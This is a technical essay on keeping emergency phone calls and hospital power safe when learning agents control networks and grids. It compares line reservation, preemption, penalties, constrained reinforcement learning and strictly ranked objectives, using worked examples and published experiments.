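With two lines reserved and p₀ set to 1 for now, p₈ is 675.8 and the terms from p₀ to p₈ add up to 2,570.9. Then p₉ = 675.8 × 0.5 ÷ 9 = 37.5, and p₁₀ = 37.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 1.9, which brings the total to about 2,610. The network therefore refuses 1.9 ÷ 2,610, or 0.07%, of emergency calls and 715.2 ÷ 2,610, or 27.4%, of ordinary ones. The last column below shows what happens if the emergency load rises tenfold:

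| Lines reserved | Emergency calls refused | Ordinary calls lost | Emergency calls refused at 5 erlangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 34.1% |
| 1 | 0.98% | 20.7% | 16.6% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 27.4% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 35.0% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 0.0005% | 43.4% | 3.8% |
| 0, with preemption | 0.00000002% | 15.4% | 1.8% |

Reserving two lines also allows a promise that doesn't depend on probabilities. Ordinary calls can never hold more than eight lines, so as long as the lines work, an emergency call always connects if fewer than two other emergency calls are in progress. This is a guarantee of the strongest kind, with W limited to at most two emergency calls at once. The 0.07% figure is a promise about each attempt, and it covers cases where three or more emergency calls coincide.

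If the network split the group into two lines for emergencies and eight for everyone else, instead of reserving two lines, emergency callers couldn't use the other eight even when they were idle. The network would then refuse 7.7% of emergency calls, about 100 times as many as with a reserve, while refusals of ordinary calls would fall only to 23.6%.

### Why an efficiency measure counts the reserve as waste

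The two reserved lines save about two emergency calls an hour, but the network refuses 31 more ordinary calls. The share of all calls that connect falls from 85.5% to 74.2%, and the average number of idle lines rises from 2.7 to 3.7. An agent told to maximize either connected calls or line use would therefore release the reserve.

Measures that include protection can still favor a small reserve. *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing* (2026) reports "reserve-efficiency", the protection gained for each reserved block of radio capacity that a controller uses. A similar ratio in the example is the number of emergency refusals prevented per hour for each reserved line. It is 2.0 with one line, 1.1 with two and 0.7 with three, because the first line prevents most of the refusals. An operator who chose the highest ratio would therefore reserve one line and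 refuse almost 1% of emergency calls, 14 times as many as with two.

A reserve raises the share of ordinary calls refused by much less in large groups of lines. If everything in the example except the reserve is ten times larger, the network has 100 lines, 80 erlangs of ordinary calls and 5 of emergency calls. Without a reserve, it refuses 1.2% of both. Two reserved lines cut emergency refusals to 0.004% and raise ordinary ones only to 1.8%. The increase in ordinary refusals is therefore largest in small rural cells.

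### Why preemption does better on paper

With preemption, an emergency call that finds all the lines busy takes one from an ordinary caller. Emergency callers then use the group as if nobody else were on it, as Yang, Fu and colleagues explain in *A Study of a Loss System with Priorities* (2023). Their refusal rate is E₁₀(0.5), or about 1.6 in ten billion. For ordinary callers, the share of calls lost is:

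(A × E_C(A) − a × E_C(a)) ÷ (A − a)

With preemption, 15.4% of ordinary calls fail in the example. The network refuses 14.5% at the start and cuts off another 0.9%, about two an hour, before they end. Preemption therefore works better than the two-line reserve for both emergency and ordinary calls. It also extends the strongest guarantee from two simultaneous emergency calls to ten.

An operator may still want a reserve, because losing a call halfway through can be worse than never being connected. Preemption might cut off a nurse talking to a doctor on an ordinary number, because the network can't recognize that call as urgent. It also works only if the network has the right flags set and acts correctly when the emergency call arrives, whereas a reserved line is already free.

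### When reservation is the best policy

For a single group of lines, a trained agent often can't find a better rule than a simple reservation rule such as "refuse ordinary calls once eight lines are busy". Hunt and Laws (1997), in *Optimization via Trunk Reservation in Single Resource Loss Systems under Heavy Traffic*, consider a network where each call earns a reward per minute, with higher rates for some types of call. If all calls need the same capacity and have the same average length, the best possible policy is a reservation policy.

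This is because the calls in progress are then interchangeable, so only the number of busy lines matters. If it is worth accepting an ordinary call with seven lines busy, it is also worth accepting one with six. The best rule therefore has a single cut-off, and an agent can improve it only by choosing a better cut-off.

The result can fail if some calls last longer or need more capacity than others, or if a call crosses several links. Hunt and Laws show that reservation is still nearly optimal on a large single link, even if the operator doesn't know how often calls arrive. Policies that rely on estimated arrival rates can do very badly when the estimates are wrong. Zachary and Ziedins (2009), in *Loss networks*, add that a large network needs only a small reserve, and that dividing capacity into fixed blocks is neither optimal nor robust. These results assume that the network can't cut off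 a call in progress, so they don't show that reservation is better than preemption.

"Best" here means the highest total reward, which depends on how much more an emergency call is worth than an ordinary one. In the example, reserving a second line increases that total only if an emergency call counts as much as at least 118 ordinary calls, and reserving a third only if it counts as much as about 1,800. Even if an operator chose a weight of 100, the best choice would be to reserve only one line.

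The operator can instead set a limit on emergency refusals and then refuse as few ordinary calls as possible. In *On Optimal Call Admission Control in Cellular Networks*, Ramjee, Towsley and Nagarajan study this problem for calls that move from one cell to another, which take priority over new calls. The best policy can then reserve a fraction of a line by accepting some lower-priority calls at random near the cut-off. If the limit in the example is 0.5%, one reserved line is too few and two are more than enough. The network can just meet the limit by reserving one line and also refusing 58% of the ordinary calls that arrive when exactly eight lines are busy. It then refuses 24.2% of ordinary calls, compared with 27.4% if it reserves two lines. Ramjee and colleagues report larger reductions of 20–50% in refused new calls.

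The saving comes entirely from removing the safety margin. If the emergency load is slightly higher than expected, the two-line reserve still meets the limit but the fractional reserve doesn't.

### What happens when the forecast is wrong

Operators size emergency lines for ordinary days. *Chapter I Standards* (2022), from California's emergency services office, Cal OES, allows one busy signal per 100 attempts on the lines that carry 911 calls. *GoS (Grade of Service)*, from the emergency-number association NENA, defines this target for the average busy hour. Illinois rules published by the state's General Assembly set a similar target for the average busy hour of the average busy day. The rules base the initial design on at least 100 seconds of emergency calls an hour for every 1,000 mobile connections. At that rate, the 0.5 erlangs in the example would come from 18,000 connections.

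Four lines used only for emergency calls would meet the 1% target at 0.5 erlangs, with 0.16% of calls refused. At 5 erlangs, 40% would be refused on the same four lines.

A load of this size is realistic. Kerr County, Texas, received 435 emergency calls in six hours during the floods of July 4, 2025, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of 911 calls during July 4 floods show panic* (2025). The recordings last 23 hours, an average of 3.8 erlangs. Between 4 and 5 a.m. there were 106 calls, or 5.6 erlangs if they were of average length. Only two dispatchers took those calls, so the calls must have been shorter than average or the recordings must include time on hold, when a caller still occupies a line. These figures cover the whole county and leave out anyone who couldn't get through.

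At an emergency load of 5 erlangs, the ten-line network in the example refuses 9.2% of emergency calls with a two-line reserve and 1.8% with preemption. No priority rule can get below 1.8% on ten lines, because the network would refuse that share even if there were no ordinary calls. If the larger group's emergency load also rises tenfold, to 50 erlangs, it refuses 5.6% of emergency calls with a two-line reserve.

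The actual results would probably be worse. Erlang's formula assumes that callers act independently, but a flood makes many people call at once, and Zukerman notes that bursts cause more refusals than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that refused callers give up, but someone stranded on a roof will redial and add to the load.

A surge in ordinary calls does much less damage. After the March 2011 earthquake in Japan, mobile voice traffic at the operator NTT DoCoMo rose to 50 or 60 times its normal level, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and operators restricted up to 95% of voice calls. If ordinary traffic in the example rises fiftyfold and emergency traffic stays the same, a network without a reserve refuses 97.5% of emergency calls. With two reserved lines, it refuses 0.26%, and more ordinary calls can barely raise that figure. They could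 still crowd the radio channel that phones use to request a connection, which a reserve of lines doesn't protect. Sizing the reserve therefore depends most on the forecast of emergency calls, and any one cell will have little data from past disasters.

### Fixed reserves and adjustable ones

Modern mobile networks let software change reserved capacity while the network is running. An operator can divide a cell's capacity into slices, each for one type of traffic, and set a minimum, dedicated and maximum share for each. The minimum share is available to the slice whenever needed, but other slices may use any of it that is idle. The dedicated share stays with the slice even when idle, and the maximum share caps what the slice can use. In *A QoE-Driven Framework for O-RAN Network Slicing* (2026), a control program for virtual-reality traffic can adjust these settings about once a second.

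The minimum share makes a large difference to a slice's speed. In an experiment in *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026), the speed of a slice with a minimum of zero fell to about 1 megabit per second when another slice became busy. The speed recovered when the researcher raised the minimum to 80% and dropped again at 40%.

Fixed shares are predictable but inflexible. *DORA* (2025), which uses them as a baseline for a learning controller, points out that other slices can't use a fixed share's idle capacity. For data traffic, a minimum share avoids much of this waste because the scheduler reassigns radio capacity every few milliseconds and can quickly take back what it has lent.

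Phone lines take longer to recover, because without preemption the network has to wait for calls to end. Suppose an agent lends out both reserved lines in the example and all ten lines fill up. When the agent tries to reclaim the two lines, the first becomes free after 12 seconds on average and the second 13 seconds later. At 5 erlangs, an emergency call arrives every 24 seconds on average, so the network may well refuse one in the meantime.

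An agent may also release a reserve when it cannot meet the protected service's target and its score gives no extra credit for coming close. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) used a language model to write control programs for a cell with one guaranteed slice and one for other traffic. The guaranteed slice had a target of 80 megabits per second, and a program scored nothing extra for getting close. When the radio signal became too weak to reach the target, the best program cut the slice to its minimum of 5% of capacity. Other traffic then ran 44.5% faster than under the best fixed division of capacity.

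That was the right choice under the scoring rule. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari note that giving credit for partial delivery would change the best choice. The same rule would be dangerous for a slice that carried emergency calls, which the one in this test did not. With 90% of capacity, the weakened slice still carried 37.1 megabits per second, enough for about 370 voice calls if each needs 0.1 megabits per second.

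The guaranteed slice still had a floor, a minimum that the program could not go below. A floor lets an operator benefit from an adjustable reserve without relying on the agent's judgement. With a floor of two lines in the example, an agent that foresees a flood can reserve four and cut emergency refusals at 5 erlangs from 9.2% to 3.8%. If it misses the flood, callers are no worse off than with a fixed reserve of two. The operator can therefore promise only the service that the floor provides, and must keep the floor out of the agent's control, for example with a separate checker that rejects any lower setting. An agent scored on connected calls will tend to stay at the floor, so the operator should choose a floor that is adequate on its own.

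## Is a penalty or an average limit in the agent's objective enough?

A floor on reserved capacity protects callers whatever the agent's objective is. Designers can also change the objective, either by subtracting a penalty when a protected service suffers or by limiting the average harm. Neither change guarantees that a hospital keeps its power or that an emergency call connects, because the agent will still cause the harm if it gains more than the penalty, or if the average stays within the limit. Both methods work better for improving performance within separately enforced limits.

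### Three feeders and one penalty

Suppose a utility is 25 MW short of power and an agent must choose which of three feeders to disconnect. The costs, in thousands of dollars, are the compensation the utility would owe, so they don't reflect the danger to patients:

| Feeder | Demand | Cost of disconnecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 MW | 10 |
| Homes | 15 MW | 20 |
| Data center | 25 MW | 60 |

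Disconnecting the hospital and the homes costs 30, and disconnecting the data center costs 60. Every other plan that sheds enough power costs more than either of these, so an agent that minimizes cost cuts off the hospital. A penalty of 50 for cutting off the hospital raises the cost of the first plan to 80, so the agent disconnects the data center instead.

Now suppose the data center signs a new contract that raises the cost of cutting it off to 100. Cutting off the hospital still costs 80, so the agent cuts off the hospital again, although nobody has changed the penalty or decided that the hospital matters less. If M is the penalty and D is the cost of cutting off the data center, the hospital is safe only when 30 + M > D. M must therefore exceed 30 when D is 60, and 70 when D is 100.

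### When a finite penalty is enough

A large enough penalty can have exactly the same effect as a ban. Bhardwaj, Narayanan and Pathapati (2022), in *Exact augmented Lagrangian duality for mixed integer convex optimization*, study problems that include whole-number decisions, such as whether a switch is open or closed. They replace a constraint Ax = b with a penalty on the size of the violation:

minimize f(x) + ρ × ‖b − Ax‖

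Here f(x) is the cost of plan x, and ρ is the penalty. If the costs are linear and some plan satisfies the constraint, some finite ρ gives the same minimum cost as enforcing the constraint. In the feeder example, the constraint is that the hospital's switch stays closed, and ρ is M.

M is safe if it is greater than C, the total penalty for disconnecting everything except the hospital (80 in the example). A plan that spares the hospital incurs a penalty of at most C, while a plan that cuts it off incurs at least M, so the agent will spare the hospital whenever it can.

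C depends on prices, as does the ρ that Bhardwaj and colleagues derive. A penalty of 171 always works if a contract caps the data center's cost at 200, but without a cap, any penalty fails at some price. A typing error that turned 60 into 600 would also cut off the hospital, but it would not affect a ban.

Uncertainty makes the required penalty much larger. Suppose the shortage starts in half an hour and the data center needs that much notice. The agent can notify the data center now, at a cost of 60. Or it can disconnect only the homes, at a cost of 20, and rely on a forecast that the wind will supply the other 10 MW. If the forecast is wrong, the hospital is the only feeder it can still disconnect. With a probability p of that happening, the expected cost of relying on the wind is:

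20 + p × (10 + M)

If p is 20% and M is 50, this comes to 32, so the agent relies on the wind. The penalty must exceed 190 to prevent that. If p is 1%, it must exceed 3,990. A finite penalty therefore sets how much risk to the hospital the agent will accept.

If the designer set M at a million, the agent would accept only risks below about one in 25,000. But very large penalties make agents hard to train. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such penalties, when rare, can dominate an agent's training. The agent may then settle on a poor policy, such as giving up nearly all useful traffic to meet one requirement.

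A penalty also has no effect on harm that the agent can't avoid. That is why the best program tested by Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari cut the guaranteed slice to its minimum once a weak signal made the target unreachable. All five neural networks trained on the same score learned to do this too. Similarly, if a utility subtracts a flat 50 from its agent's score for any interruption at the hospital, the agent loses no more by taking all 10 MW than by taking one. Subtracting points for each megawatt would avoid this.

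### Why a price per failure can miss the limit

Some rules allow a certain amount of harm, and a simple price handles these badly. Suppose an operator allows five failed emergency calls a month, and its agent can run the network in three ways:

| Setting | Monthly reward | Failed emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 100 | 10 |
| Moderate | 40 | 4 |
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |

The moderate setting earns the most within the limit. But if the operator deducts a fixed penalty for each failed call, the agent will never choose that setting. It will choose the aggressive setting at any penalty below 9 and the cautious one at any penalty above 9.

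Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing happens in a small continuous problem. They argue that fixed penalties of this kind are often the wrong choice for non-negotiable requirements. Their criticism doesn't cover penalties that apply only to violations. If the operator set a penalty of more than 12 for each failure beyond the fifth, the agent would choose the moderate setting.

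They also object that a penalty makes decisions hard to see. If an engineer lowers the hospital's penalty from 50 to 25, cutting off the hospital costs 55, less than the data center's original cost of 60, so the agent cuts off the hospital. The change looks like routine tuning in the records. A written limit is easier to audit because anyone can check whether the system meets it, and relaxing it is a visible change.

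### Constrained decision processes and their multipliers

A constrained Markov decision process states the limit directly. Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of policy π over a period and J_c(π) the expected total harm. The problem is:

maximize J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The limit d is now part of the problem, so nobody has to guess a price. The usual way to solve the problem is to let the training process find the price, using a function called the Lagrangian:

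L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the current price of a unit of harm. Training then works like this:

1. Set λ to zero.
2. Train the agent for a while to make L as large as possible at the current λ.
3. Estimate the harm J_c from simulated runs.
4. Replace λ with λ + η × (J_c − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η controls how fast the price moves.
5. Return to step 2 until the policy and the price settle.

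The penalty weight rises when the agent causes more harm than the limit allows and falls when it causes less. Setting η to zero keeps the weight fixed, so a fixed penalty is a special case of this method. Adjusting the weight automatically can save a lot of work. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, engineers wanted a neural network with at least half its connections removed. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven training runs, while a method that adjusted the penalty needed one.

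With the three network settings, a limit of five failures and η = 1, training goes as follows:

| Round | Price λ | Best setting | Failed calls | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | aggressive | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | aggressive | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | cautious | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | aggressive | 10 | 10 |

From then on, the agent alternates between the cautious and aggressive settings. It averages five failed calls a month, exactly the limit, and a reward of 55, compared with 40 for the moderate setting. Tossing a coin each month to choose between the two extreme settings is therefore better than the moderate setting by the standard of the constrained problem, even though ten calls, twice the limit, fail in every aggressive month.

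If training stops after an aggressive round, the operator may install a policy that breaks the limit every month. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, warns that these methods guarantee a limit only in expectation and only once training has converged. For average limits, Peng and colleagues prove only that some of the policies produced in training approach compliance, and the cautious rounds above would satisfy that guarantee. Smaller steps and damping can reduce the swings, and Ramirez and colleagues needed damping to reach the right answer in their small problem.

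The multiplier also tends to turn a limit into a target. When the agent stays well within the limit, the penalty for harm falls, and the agent can increase its reward by causing more harm. If the operator allows 0.1% of emergency calls to fail and gains anything from those failures, a well-trained agent will let the full 0.1% fail.

### What a yearly average permits

If emergency calls are evenly spread over the year, a limit of 0.1% allows every call to fail for:

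0.001 × 8,760 hours = 8.76 hours

An outage at night, when people make fewer calls, could last longer without breaking the limit, and a regional outage could last longer still. If a national operator handles 400 emergency calls an hour, as in the earlier calculation for Optus, 0.1% of a year's calls is about 3,500. The 455 calls that failed in September 2025 would have used 13% of that allowance.

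The limit in a constrained decision process is weaker than this because J_c is an average over all possible outcomes. A policy with a one-in-ten chance of an 87.6-hour outage, and no failures otherwise, also has an expected failure rate of 0.1%.

Many versions also discount the future by multiplying harm t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below one. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a failed call ten minutes from now counts 0.24% as much as one now. An agent trained this way has almost no reason to keep a phone mast's batteries charged for a power cut later in the day.

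### Limits for every step and limits on probability

One fix is to average over a shorter period. A limit of 0.1% for each day allows only 86 seconds of total failure a day, provided that it applies to actual failures and not to an expected value. Shortening the period to a single step gives a per-step constraint, which allows no failures at any step.

How well software can enforce such a constraint depends on what the constraint limits. In *A Constrained Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Network Slicing*, Liu, Ding and Liu distinguish limits on quantities a program can calculate exactly, such as the number of channels an action leaves free, from limits on quantities it has to predict, such as the delay callers will experience. In both cases, the software can replace a forbidden action with a nearby permitted one, but for delay it relies on a learned model that may be wrong.

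Peng and colleagues keep the per-step limit in the objective and add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. They prove that violations vanish as the penalty's weight goes to infinity, but their experiments use weights only up to 100,000. The theory also assumes that a policy that meets a limit in total meets it at every step on average. This assumption fails in an 8.76-hour outage. They acknowledge that it looks strict and suggest restricting the choice of policies to make it hold.

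Another repair is a chance constraint, the per-period promise described earlier, which limits the probability of any failed emergency call to at most δ. The multiplier method can handle this if the designer adds a flag to the state that starts at 0 and changes to 1 at the first failed call. The flag's expected value at the end of the period is the probability of at least one failure. The constraint prevents the agent from allowing a few failures every day. But once the flag is 1, further failures don't change it, so the agent has no reason to prevent more of them that day. The operator therefore needs a second limit on the number of failures. Testing is also slow, because showing that the probability of a failure is below 0.001 per day with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 simulated days without one.

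### What the network experiments found

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on video, games and office traffic, where a brief violation is an annoyance. An early example is SafeSlicing (2021), which Liu, Choi and Han describe in *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*. It divided a small laboratory network among three video-analysis applications. Each was supposed to respond within 0.6 seconds, and together they could use at most 80% of any resource.

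When an agent learned on the live network with fixed penalties, the three applications met the time limit in only 57%, 23% and 43% of cases. SafeSlicing used multipliers to control average response time and a separate neural network to keep every action within the 80% cap. It never exceeded the cap in the final evaluation. A method that used only multipliers exceeded the cap 12.7% of the time, about as often as fixed penalties did (12.4%). SafeSlicing's average response time was 0.60 seconds, equal to the limit, so many individual responses may have taken longer.

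*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) aims to control delays at each moment as well as on average. In its simulation, one base station serves video, voice calls and virtual-reality games, and an agent divides the station's capacity among them every tenth of a second. The agent's reward falls as delays approach their limits. A second program, trained on past data, predicts the delay each action will cause. If the predicted delay is over the limit, this program substitutes the nearest action that it predicts to be safe.

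Nagib and colleagues tested SafeSlice under four conditions, combining familiar or unfamiliar traffic with either the original 10-millisecond limit for games or a stricter 5-millisecond one. SafeSlice had up to 93.24% fewer momentary violations than the baselines. In that best case, it would still have about 68 violations for every 1,000 in the baseline. Most of the improvement came from the second program. An agent with the same reward but without that program broke the long-term limit in all four conditions. An agent trained with multipliers kept violations low only when conditions resembled those in its training.

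Prediction error may explain some of the remaining violations, since the predictions were typically wrong by about 4.4 milliseconds and the limit is 5. But a version with perfect predictions performed slightly worse than SafeSlice, so in some cases there may have been no safe action to choose.

Training conditions mattered just as much in a simulation of an energy-saving agent by Kumar (2026), in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO*. Each second, the agent decides which of seven cells to put into light or deep sleep. A violation means too much delay or too large a loss of speed. The savings below are relative to leaving every cell on:

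| Controller | Energy saved, normal traffic | Violations, normal traffic | Violations, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no service limits | 66.1% | 83.8% | 99.9% |
| Agent trained only on normal traffic | 56.7% | 0.04% | 47.4% |
| Agent trained with multipliers on both | 41.4% | 0.72% | 0% |
| Simple rule based on how busy each cell is | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |

Multipliers helped, but only in conditions like those in training. An agent that had seen only normal traffic looked almost perfect until traffic became heavy. In normal traffic, the simple rule saved more energy than the fully trained agent and had no violations. Kumar points out that the rule switched cells between modes more than twice as often. That is a fair objection for an operator worried about unstable service, but the comparison gives little reason to trust the trained agent with emergency calls.

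A small error in a controller's model of the network can also cause it to violate a limit. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari simulated a cell that carried 10% less data than its controller assumed. The controller missed its target 79.9% of the time, up from 2.4%. Because the controller was a readable program and not a neural network, they could fix it by changing one line.

*Safety-Aware Multi-Class QoS Control in SD-WAN via Ensemble-Based Neural CBFs* (Bista, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports more modest results for wide-area networks. It simulates two company sites connected by a public internet route and a private one. Once a second, an agent decides how to divide voice, video and other traffic between the routes. Voice must arrive within 40 milliseconds with at most 1% of its data lost, and video has looser limits.

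Under heavy load, a standard agent met the voice limits 76.4% of the time and both the voice and video limits 37.2% of the time. A custom agent with a penalty for violations reached 85.1% and 63.2%. Adding a filter that corrects actions before they take effect raised these figures to 90.2% and 73.5%, which still left voice outside its limits almost 10% of the time. If the filter finds no action it predicts to be safe, it picks the least harmful one. Bista and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee.

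### Why these methods are still useful

The best argument for penalties and average limits is that they help an agent perform well within limits enforced elsewhere. Averages are a suitable measure for energy use, battery wear and refusals of ordinary calls, because a bad hour in any of them does little lasting harm. Ramirez and colleagues also accept penalties for preferences that an operator is willing to trade off.

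Penalties and average limits can also make outside enforcement work better, because an agent that seldom proposes forbidden actions loses less performance to corrections. In Bista and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained on the corrected actions, and the filter intervened on about 35% of actions early in training but only about 15% by the end.

Peng and colleagues divide the work explicitly. In one simulation, five drones act as flying base stations. A separate safety system stops them from flying too close together, and the learning agent chooses their routes, channels and transmission power. During training, the agent carried about 55 megabits per second with the safety system and 48 without it, because the system steered it away from useless experiments. In 100 tests, the drones never broke the spacing rule, while an agent trained with multipliers alone broke it 10% of the time. (A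 hundred tests without a violation could still hide a true rate of up to about 3%.)

When Peng and colleagues used the agent with more drones than it had trained on, the enforced limit held but the learned one did not. With ten drones, the agent still proposed a movement that broke the spacing rule only 0.1% of the time, and the safety system blocked those movements. But the success rate of the drones' broadcasts, which the agent had learned to keep at 100%, fell to 52%. Perhaps no agent could have kept it at 100% with ten drones sharing five channels, but the safety system enforced only the spacing rule, so the broadcasts had no backup when the learned policy failed.

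A utility could divide the work in the same way with the three feeders. It would remove the hospital from the list of feeders the agent can disconnect, and let the agent use costs and penalties to choose between the homes and the data center. The data center's cost could then rise to 100 or 10,000 without putting the hospital at risk. This works as long as disconnecting the other two feeders is enough to cover the shortage. If the utility might have to disconnect all three, it also needs to decide the order.

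## What changes if the protected service is ranked strictly first?

A utility can also put the hospital first without setting a price on its power. It tells the agent to take as little power as possible from the hospital, and to consider cost only when choosing between plans that are equally good for the hospital. This strict ranking is called a lexicographic objective, after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. No gain elsewhere can justify harm to the hospital, and the agent can still choose a plan when some harm is unavoidable. But the agent may give up a great deal elsewhere for almost no extra safety at the hospital.

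### Three ways to write the hospital's priority

Let x be a plan that sheds enough power, h(x) the megawatts it takes from the hospital, and f(x) its cost in thousands of dollars. The utility can write the hospital's priority in three ways:

weighted sum: minimize f(x) + 5 × h(x)

hard constraint: minimize f(x), subject to h(x) = 0

strict ranking: minimize h(x), then minimize f(x) among the plans with the smallest h(x)

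A weight of 5 per megawatt equals the earlier penalty of 50 for cutting off the whole hospital. With the same three feeders, the agent disconnects:

| Situation | Weighted sum | Hard constraint | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW short, data center costs 60 | data center | data center | data center |
| 25 MW short, data center costs 100 | hospital and homes | data center | data center |
| 45 MW short | all three | no solution | all three |

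The ranking and the hard constraint lead to the same choice as long as some plan spares the hospital. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) makes the same comparison for a route past a dangerous area. A ranking and a zero-risk constraint both lead to a detour around it, while a penalty leads to a shortcut through it.

Even when the hospital is ranked first, keeping the grid running takes priority. Every plan must shed enough load to prevent a collapse, because a collapse could cut off the hospital's power too.

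### Which assumption about preferences has to go

The usual argument for giving an agent a single score rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They made four assumptions about a person choosing between gambles. The person can compare any two gambles, ranks them consistently, and keeps the same order when both are mixed with the same third gamble. The fourth assumption, continuity, is that if gamble p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. A person who meets all four assumptions acts as if maximizing the expected value of one number.

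A strict ranking violates continuity, which requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Let p be a profitable night on which every emergency call connects, q a less profitable night on which every emergency call also connects, and r a night on which one fails. If no profit can justify any extra risk of a failed call, even a 99.9999% chance of p with a 0.0001% chance of r is worse than q. The gamble becomes better than q only when the chance of r is exactly zero, so no chance of r makes the two equally good.

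Hausner showed in 1954 that someone who meets only the other three assumptions still maximizes an expected value, but of a list of numbers compared in order. His theorem doesn't say how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues shorten it to two numbers by adding an assumption called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The agent then compares plans by:

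(probability of staying safe, expected reward if safe)

The second number matters only when the options tie on the first, so the agent needs both numbers at every decision. In one example, an agent crosses a small map where some squares carry a 10% risk. From one square, it gives up a large reward because the other route is safer. From another, both routes are equally risky, so it takes the one with the larger reward.

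*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no ordinary single reward can reproduce this behavior outside trivial cases. A single reward that never contradicts the first goal has to be equivalent to that goal, so it can't also use the second goal to break ties. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) does combine ranked goals into one reward, but it effectively bans any action that does too much harm to a higher goal by giving it a reward of minus infinity. In a known, fixed system, a large finite penalty may still be enough, as it was for the feeders when a contract capped the data center's cost.

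A ranking also removes the need to choose at random. In the earlier example of a network with three settings, the best policy under an average limit switched randomly between the aggressive and cautious settings. If failed emergency calls rank first, the agent chooses the cautious setting every month. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a ranked problem with finitely many states and actions has a best policy without randomness, whatever state the system starts in. The proof assumes that both numbers are discounted, meaning that later outcomes count less, so it does not cover the plain probability of staying safe, which is not discounted.

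### How an agent learns a ranked policy

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two families of algorithms. The first keeps a separate estimate for each goal. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total the agent expects on goal i if it takes action a in state s. To choose an action, the agent does the following:

1. It lists every available action.
2. It discards those whose Q₁ is more than a tolerance τ below the best.
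3. Among the rest, it discards those whose Q₂ is more than τ below the best remaining one, and continues down the list of goals.
4. It picks at random from the actions that are left.

Suppose an ordinary call arrives in a nearly full cell, and accepting it would add 0.01 to the expected number of failed emergency calls. With τ = 0.005, the agent refuses the call. With τ = 0.02, the agent keeps both options in step 2 and accepts the call because accepting is better for the second goal.

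The second family trains a neural network on the first goal and, more slowly, on the second. A multiplier puts more weight on the first goal if its score falls below what the neural network has already achieved. This is the Lagrangian method again, but nobody has to choose the limit in advance. That helps an operator who wants the phone network or power grid to be as safe as possible but doesn't know what level of safety is achievable.

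Skalse and colleagues prove that the first family reaches a correctly ranked policy, but the proof requires finitely many states and actions, an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often, and a τ smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. Designers generally can't know that gap beforehand. Trying every action would include repeatedly disconnecting a hospital, which no utility would allow, so the training would have to take place in a simulator. The second family has the same convergence guarantee as the training method it builds on. Neither family guarantees safety during learning.

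In one experiment by Skalse and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid with unsafe squares while random pushes knocked it off course. The first-family algorithm was the safest of those tested but earned no reward at all. In another experiment, agents drove a simulated car through a busy junction. With every algorithm, the agents crashed about as often as random driving but still increased their reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. In a phone network, this behaviour would be dangerous, because an agent that never learned to protect emergency calls would go on to connect more ordinary ones, and the overall success rate would look good.

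### Why a ranking on paper may not survive training

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, adjust each training update so that, to a first approximation, it doesn't lower the score on any higher-ranked goal. If no such update exists, the method drops the lowest-ranked goal and tries again. On a small map where avoiding an obstacle ranked above reaching a target, the method did both, though it was tested only on two-dimensional maps and with a fixed order of goals. Two earlier ranking methods, one of them from Skalse and colleagues, scored higher on reaching the target but failed to avoid the obstacle, so an operator has to test whether a trained agent follows its ranking.

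An agent can also learn from stored records, which avoids experiments on a live grid. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent this way to minimize several measures of harm in order of importance and then to maximize reward. In the last stage, it subtracts a weighted penalty for harm from the reward so that this stage doesn't undo the earlier training. The training therefore trades harm against reward, even though the stated objective doesn't allow that trade-off.

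They also calculate how much data a given accuracy requires. By their formula, halving the permitted error takes four times as much data, and doubling the planning horizon takes 16 times as much. The calculation assumes that the records cover whatever the new policy might do, but a utility's records contain few blackouts.

### Giving up everything for one part in ten billion

Suppose an emergency call has a 1 in a billion chance of failing when a network runs normally, and a 0.9 in a billion chance if the network refuses all ordinary calls. An agent that ranks emergency calls strictly first would refuse all ordinary calls, so nobody could phone a doctor or a relative. If people make a million emergency calls a year, this would prevent one failed emergency call every 10,000 years on average.

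The agent also couldn't know that the difference was real. Telling these two failure rates apart would take hundreds of billions of simulated calls, and small errors in the world model could easily outweigh the difference. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict rankings suit only goals that nobody should trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon.

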